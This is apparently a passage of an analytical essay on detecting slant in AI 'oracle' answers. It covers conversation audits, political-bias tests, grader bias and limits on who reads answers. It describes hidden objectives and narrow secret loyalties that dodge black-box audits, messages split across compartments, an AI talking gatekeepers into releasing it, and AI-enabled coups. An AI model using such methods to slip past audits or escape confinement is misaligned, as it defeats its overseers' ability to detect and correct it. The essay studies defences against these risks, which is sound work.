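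With three oracles, she could accept whatever answer at least two of them give. One dishonest oracle can then no longer block a true answer that the other two agree on, but it can still decide yes/no questions on which they disagree. If the two honest oracles disagree on one yes/no question in twenty, the third decides 500 questions out of 10,000.

### Analysis of real conversations

AI companies already study large numbers of conversations together. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. A program then groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and a short description. Analysts can explore the groups without reading the conversations.

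In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analysing two million would cost about $1,000, although sorting answers by the side they favour is a different task and may cost more.

Clio has found patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but Anthropic's staff investigated, found coordinated abuse, and removed the accounts. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Staff also ran Clio on conversations about politics in the months before the 2024 US elections.

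These investigations looked across users and sessions for misuse by users, not for slant in the model's answers. Clio usually groups conversations by what people ask for, so a one-point slant would not form its own group. Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not suited to rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. It also covers only conversations, not what people do afterwards.

The method could be adapted to look for slant. In a later project, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the researcher receives only categories and percentages. A researcher looking for slant could ask, "Which side does this answer favour?"

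Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In a sample that size, the smallest slant an auditor could detect would be about 0.3 points if all the conversations concerned the same choice, and 2.8 points if only one in a hundred did. None of the studies tested for slant, because the groups were interested in how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time coding agents save.

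The pilot also showed that conversations are hard to audit when nobody is allowed to read them. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and researchers cannot check the originals to find the error. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

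### Privacy and totals

An audit across sessions requires somebody to keep records, and those records contain people's medical, legal and personal questions. Clio protects privacy in several ways. For example, its models have instructions to leave out private details, and the program discards groups that come from too few accounts. For the 2026 pilot, Imperial College London also audited the privacy of the data, and its testers could not identify any user.

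In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio and artificial medical conversations to show that an attacker could extract private details despite all of Clio's privacy layers. They argue that the outside audit did not consider this kind of attacker, and that only formal guarantees would be enough.

Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions. An audit for slant is easier to protect because it needs only totals. In a sample of 19,600 answers, the number favouring one option typically varies by about 70 through chance. Differential privacy, the method described earlier for databases, could protect each answer by adding a random error to this total. At the fairly strict setting ε = 0.1, the added error would typically be about 14. The combined error would typically be about 71, so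 the auditor could detect slant almost as well as she could without the added error.

This estimate treats each answer as a separate record. Protecting someone who contributed fifty answers would require accepting a larger error or limiting how many of their answers the auditor counts. The program that sorts the answers must still read them, so the guarantee covers only the published results.

Privacy agreements also limit what companies can examine. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some traffic from customers who build their own products on Claude, but it excludes certain organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. The audit would miss a slant that appeared mainly in those organisations' work, however many other conversations it covered.

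### Tests of political even-handedness

Companies can also collect many answers by giving the model test prompts, without using anyone's private conversations. The same weights produce the answers in every session, so the test answers are evidence about the answers users receive. The two most detailed tests that AI companies have published are about politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A language model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

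Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the time, three outside organisations were working with the company on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the responses for five kinds of bias. One is asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate. This is close to the selective reporting in the medicine example. OpenAI found moderate bias in responses to emotionally charged prompts, and strongly charged liberal prompts affected its models more than strongly charged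 conservative ones. It reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT responses and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. This figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could show bias. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it still uses the 2025 evaluation.

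The study of real responses covers many users, but it grades each response alone. A system that favours one party in 51% of its acceptable answers might never produce a response that a grader would flag. The overall scores in both tests also measure the amount of bias but not its direction. A system can score 95% whether all its failures favour one party or half favour each, but the failures add up only in the first case.

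Companies could fix this by recording which side each response or pair of responses favours and publishing the totals. With 1,350 pairs, they could reliably detect a slant of about 3.8 points. They would need 19,600 pairs to detect a one-point slant, which is practical when models write and grade the answers.

A larger test would still have to resemble real use. Anthropic's 2025 test covers single responses to short prompts, mostly about US politics. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' preferences between countries could change with the kind of writing, so a result for essays may not hold for advice. A system could also recognise the test and behave differently, especially if the prompts are public, as Anthropic's are. The auditors of the random thousand avoid this by choosing from questions the system has already answered for real readers.

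### Looking for a hidden objective

Some auditors examine the model itself for hidden objectives. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue one and challenged four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included studying the model's internals and training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing such methods on models with hidden behaviours. Because researchers planted these behaviours, they can measure how often an audit misses them.

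The findings of these audits apply to every session that runs on the same weights, even though the auditors do not look at users' sessions. The audits are most useful when the slant comes from a long-term goal, the first cause discussed earlier. If the slant is only a habit from the training data, the model has no hidden objective for the auditors to discover.

A narrow objective is hard to find by chance. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an increase, under certain conditions, in the probability of outputs that favour a specific actor. Suppose the conditions hold in one conversation out of 10,000, and the system favours that actor in 90% of those conversations instead of 50%. An auditor who knew the conditions could detect this from about a dozen answers given under them, but one who could only count all answers together would need about 1.2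 billion. Learning the conditions therefore helps far more than collecting more answers, which is a reason to study the model's training and internal workings as well as its output.

### What counts as neutral

The arithmetic so far assumes that an even-handed system would favour each option half the time, which is often wrong. If seven out of ten good studies find that a medicine works, a system that gives both conclusions equal support misleads its readers. The auditor needs to know what share to expect, and collecting more answers does not reduce an error in that figure. If reasonable experts disagree about whether the right share is 48% or 52%, she cannot show that 51% is a slant, however many answers she has.

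Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 post that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it. Fortune (2025) reports that the company was publicising its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI". A government that can punish a developer for political slant can influence what the developer treats as neutral.

Pairs of opposing prompts avoid part of the problem, since the grader compares the two responses with each other instead of with an ideal answer. This works well for requests where both sides deserve the same help, such as persuasive essays, but less well for questions of fact, where the evidence may be stronger on one side. Someone must also decide which positions are opposites and which topics to include. A test made up only of partisan disputes would not reveal that a system favours mining companies in its investment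 advice.

An operator can instead compare the system with its own past by saving its answers to a fixed set of questions and asking the same questions every month. This detects change, but not any slant that was there at the start. She could also compare its answers with those of a panel of human experts, as in the proposal to keep a system close to a trusted reference. This measures how far the system differs from the panel, which may have a slant of its own.

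For forecasts, the counterfactual oracle's erased answers provide a better baseline, but they cannot settle whether an answer about abortion or taxes is balanced.

### Auditors who share the slant

A human auditor who reads and grades 19,600 slanted answers is exposed to far more of the slant than most customers are. Her idea of a balanced answer may shift as she works, much as judgements of faces did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, so that later answers seem more neutral than they would have at first.

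The operator can reduce this effect by dividing the answers among a hundred graders, who would read 196 each. She can also mix in answers from other systems and hide which system wrote each one. If she has graders score some answers at both the beginning and end of their work, a change in those scores will show that their standard has moved. These precautions do more to keep the measurement accurate than to protect the graders, who still have to read the answers.

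A language model does not get tired, but it may have the same slant as the system it is grading. If both learned from text that describes one party's policies in warmer terms, the grader may treat that warmth as ordinary wording, and the audit will then miss the slant. The risk is greatest when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main grader in 2025 and checked the results with other models. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This makes it less likely that the scores depend on one model's peculiarities. But graders that learned from similar text could agree because they share a slant. The five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested shared a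 slant on bare questions about countries.

Checking why graders disagree can reveal mistakes in their ratings. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Sonnet and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4's responses. Anthropic investigated and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked. An auditor who relied on GPT-5 alone would have missed some of these evasions.

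The operator can test her graders by planting a slant of known size. For example, she might take 40,000 balanced answers, have people rewrite 800 of them to favour one option, and see whether the audit detects the resulting shift of one percentage point. If the audit misses the shift, a clean result means little. If the audit detects it, she has evidence only about the kinds of slant her writers thought to plant, and they may have overlooked the same things as the graders.

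## Limits on how many people see the answers

An audience limit restricts who may see the answers before anyone reads them, whereas an audit can find a slant only afterward. How much the limit achieves depends on whom it covers.

### Whom an answer reaches

Suppose a hospital must choose its standard prescription for high blood pressure from two equally good drugs. A pharmacist asks the oracle, a colleague reviews the reply, and the medical director reads it and picks a drug. Over the next year 40,000 patients take that drug, though none of them has heard of the oracle. The answer has affected four groups: those who ask, those who review, those who act on what they read, and those it reaches later through reports, code and decisions. In a small clinic, one pharmacist might ask, review and decide herself.

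Only one person at this hospital puts questions to the oracle, but that does nothing to reduce the number of patients. The same is true of beliefs. Imagine that fifty people may read a system's answers, and that each answer shifts each of them by e. Each of the fifty also writes reports for 1,000 other people, who pick up a tenth of the shift. The two effects are

50 × e = 50e and 50 × 1,000 × 0.1e = 5,000e,

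so the fifty readers account for about 1% of the total. Cutting them to twenty-five would halve both figures, unless the twenty-five who remained took over the others' reports. In most organisations they would have to, because the reports still need writing.

Code can spread without loss. People can doubt a report, but a computer that installs an update runs any code the oracle suggested for it. Answers can also reach people through later models trained on them.

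### What a small audience prevents

In the earlier voting example, 10,000 readers each became one percentage point more likely to choose an option, which was worth 100 votes. With 50 readers, the same slant is worth half a vote if they don't influence anyone else.

Fifty people are also few enough to train and supervise. An operator can record their opinions before their first session, repeat the questions every few months, and compare their responses with those of colleagues who never see the AI's answers. But if opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, comparing fifty readers with even a very large group of colleagues would reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more. Measuring how much each reader's opinions have changed since the first session should detect smaller shifts, since people usually differ from one another more than they change.

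A small audience also keeps decisions independent. Suppose eleven board members vote on a question that has a right answer, and each of them is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their mistakes partly cancel, and the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, summed over k = 6, …, 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of eleven. If all eleven rely on one source that is right 60% of the time, they all vote the same way, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. Each member is as reliable as before, but the board is less reliable.

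An oracle might well be right more often than the board members, so the table includes a source that is right 80% of the time. The last column shows what happens when the source deliberately gives the wrong answer. Members who follow the source copy its answer, and the rest vote independently.

| Members who follow the source | Board is right (source right 60% of the time) | Board is right (source right 80% of the time) | Board is wrong (source lies) |
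|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 79% | 37% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% | 68% |
| 5 | 62% | 81% | 95% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 80% | 100% |

With the better source, the board is most accurate when only three members follow it. It is then more accurate than the source itself, because the other eight members correct some of the source's mistakes. The members would not arrive at this arrangement on their own. A member who is right 60% of the time does better to copy a source that is right 80% of the time, so if all eleven see the answer and each votes sensibly, all eleven will copy it. Restricting access can therefore make the board more accurate, even though it denies eight members good information.

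But the gain is small, and it disappears if the three readers persuade the others before the vote. The last column also shows that a dishonest source with three followers can mislead the board most of the time.

The same effect can operate across institutions. If a hundred hospitals choose between the two drugs by tossing a coin, about fifty will pick each. If all hundred ask an oracle with a slight preference for the first drug, they may all pick that one. If that drug has a hidden fault, every hospital's patients will suffer from it, and no hospital will have patients on the other drug for comparison. If only ten hospitals use the oracle and the rest toss coins, about 55 will pick the first drug.

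### What a small audience makes worse

Each reader matters more when there are few of them, especially if they hold power. A slant that sways one reader in a million barely affects an election, but swaying the only person who sets interest rates could affect a whole economy. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a superintelligent oracle could work out each individual's weaknesses and play on rivalries between people. Having only five readers could make this easier, because the system would have fewer people to study.

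Whether more readers increase or reduce this danger depends on what one reader can do alone. According to the same paper, Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of his five role-played games. If a confined AI could persuade 60% of gatekeepers, independently of one another, and any one of five could release it, it would get out 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). If all five had to agree, it would get out 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Adding gatekeepers raises the first figure and lowers the second. Five games are far too few to estimate a success rate, and 8% is probably too low, since an argument that persuades one gatekeeper may persuade the others. Even so, an operator who admits more readers should also require more of them to agree before anyone acts.

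A small audience also includes fewer people who might notice a problem. If one reader in 10,000 would spot and report a subtle error, the chance that somebody does is 0.5% with fifty readers and 63% with 10,000. Experts can partly make up for the smaller number. If one expert in a hundred would spot the error, fifty experts have a 39% chance of catching it.

The most serious objection to limiting who sees the answers is that it could help someone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that senior officials in AI projects or governments could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattack, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. A forum summary of *AI-enabled coups* adds that company heads or officials could demand such access on grounds of security or productivity. A leader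 who wanted sole use of a powerful oracle could therefore claim that she was protecting everyone else from its cumulative influence.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Limiting the number of readers only partly conflicts with these recommendations, because even a small group can come from different organisations. Ten readers from ten organisations with opposing interests are much less likely than ten from one office to use the answers to seize power together. An audience limit should therefore specify the number of institutions represented as well as the number of readers.

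Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) also discuss the social danger of an oracle, and consider publishing questions, or voting on them, before anyone asks them. Publishing a question warns outsiders what the operators are trying to do without exposing anyone to the answer. If a ruling party had to announce its plan to ask how to win every seat in parliament, its opponents could object, and a vote would let them stop the question.

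Neither rule suits every question. A company that published its questions about unrepaired flaws in its software would tell attackers where to look. The rules are also better at preventing abuse by the operators than at preventing slant. If voters have read the oracle's earlier answers, those answers may influence which questions they want to ask.

### Rotation, compartments, separation and delay

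Rotating operators limits how far the system can move any one of them. In the earlier model of fading influence, with e = 0.1 points and 99% of the accumulated shift surviving until the next answer, an operator who reads 1,000 answers moves by about 10 points. If twenty-five operators take turns and each reads forty answers, each moves by only 3.3 points and can start to drift back when her turn ends. But the shifts total 83 points across the twenty-five people, instead of 10 points in one person. Rotation therefore helps when the danger is that one powerful person becomes thoroughly persuaded, but it makes the problem worse when the readers are voters, because the small shifts add up across them.

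A new operator may also notice a slant in the answers that her predecessor had stopped seeing. She is less likely to notice it if she starts by reading his notes, from which she may pick up both the slant and his trust in the system.

Compartments divide readers into groups that may not share answers, as intelligence agencies do under the "need to know" rule. They protect against assembly, where somebody has to bring the pieces of a hidden message together. If an operator sends each answer to one of ten compartments at random, the two halves of a message will reach the same compartment one time in ten, and five pieces will all reach the same one one time in 10,000. However, compartments don't protect against a slant shared by all the answers, because it reaches every compartment, and they prevent readers in different compartments from comparing answers to detect it. Whoever audits the answers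 or combines the finished work also has to see across compartments, so a complete hidden message could still reach that person.

Another rule separates the people who ask from the people who decide. The decider never talks to the oracle, so it cannot flatter her or learn what persuades her. This works best if she writes down the question and her criteria in advance and receives facts she can check. If the asker only reports that the oracle recommends the second option, the decider is still following the oracle, and she knows less about its reasoning than if she had asked it herself.

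Delaying a forecast until after the event it predicts prevents it from changing that event. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, predictions change a company's profits only because investors read them, so releasing them after the quarter ends would leave profits unchanged. Withholding answers about an election until polls close would remove their effect on that vote, though not on the next one. A delay also gives reviewers time to test an answer before it spreads, but many forecasts are useless by the time it is safe to publish them.

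An operator can also release a summary instead of the answers. Someone who reads twenty answers and writes one page in her own words will probably destroy any message hidden in the answers' exact wording. But she cannot restore what the system left out, so if she accurately summarized the selectively silent oracle's findings, she would still report that the medicine probably works. She is also exposed to the full influence of all twenty answers, so the operator needs to monitor her opinions more than anyone else's.

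### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to some of their most advanced AI capabilities in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners instead of releasing it generally (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and says that more than 40 other organisations also received access. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic meant the programme to give defenders a head start over attackers.

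According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. At that time, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

OpenAI restricted one use of a model rather than the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra would be available soon, but at first only a group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT customers access for everything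 else within days.

In both cases the purpose was to prevent harm from cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* names two dangers: malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. It does not include changes in what legitimate users believe. These models are also not confined, since they can write and run code. The releases therefore show that a developer can restrict access to a powerful system, but they do not test whether doing so reduces cumulative influence.

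Limits on how many people see a model's answers tend to loosen in practice. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that had passed its checks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the cyber verification programme could also use the model through a security product.

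OpenAI also faced pressure to widen access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a complaint from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using unrestricted models. By then, according to OpenAI, thousands of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak.

Restricting a product does not necessarily restrict the model behind it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the broadly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Those safeguards block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. They would not block a slant in ordinary advice, which would reach Fable's users however few organisations had access to Mythos.

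The restricted releases also gave a few institutions the power to decide who gets access. On 12 June the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5. Later that month it approved access for more than 100 American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* connects Project Glasswing's privileged access with the worry about coups, arguing that some routes to a coup become more plausible if a model lets fewer people carry out a coordinated attack on important digital systems. That does not mean the partners are likely to plot a coup, and they are numerous and have different interests, as Davidson and colleagues would want. Their names are also public, so outsiders can more easily see who has the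 advantage than they can with OpenAI's unnamed testers.

Glasswing partners share information and methods with one another, which is the opposite of what a compartment rule would require. Sharing makes sense for fixing software quickly and could help partners notice a slant, but it would also let them assemble a message split between them. OpenAI's programme for security companies comes closer to separating the people who ask from the people who decide. In one of its arrangements, OpenAI says, trained staff at the partner company operate the model and customers "receive the outcome".

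### A restricted group and a public audience

Public assistants have no comparable limit. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom over 100 million paid, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that the weekly figure had grown by 200 million in two months. These figures come from OpenAI and count people, whereas Anthropic's figures for Glasswing count organisations.

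Limiting the audience would greatly reduce this kind of influence. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations has 500 people who use the model, the audience is 100,000. If one person in a thousand asks about the same two-way vote, and each answer makes the reader one percentage point more likely to vote a certain way, the expected effect is one vote. With 1.2 billion users, the same assumptions give 12,000 votes.

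Limiting how many people see the answers would make much less difference to influence through software. Many Glasswing partners use the model to write patches, which are small repairs to existing code, and many of those who joined in June maintain code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is an estimate of an attack's damage, not a patch's reach, but it gives some idea of how many people depend on these organisations' software.

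The work of OpenAI's restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, also reached people beyond its users. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI sent software maintainers 304 critical findings from the model's work, with proposed patches. If such a model consistently chose one of two equally good encryption libraries, a reviewer could correctly approve every patch, and that choice would still spread to people who had never used the model.

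Researchers could use Glasswing's gradual expansion to look for this. In June, the 50 early partners had been using the model for about two months and the 150 newcomers had not yet started. Researchers could have compared how many organisations in each group had recently adopted a particular library. With groups this small, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. Anthropic also did not choose the early partners at random, so researchers would need to know what each group was using before April.
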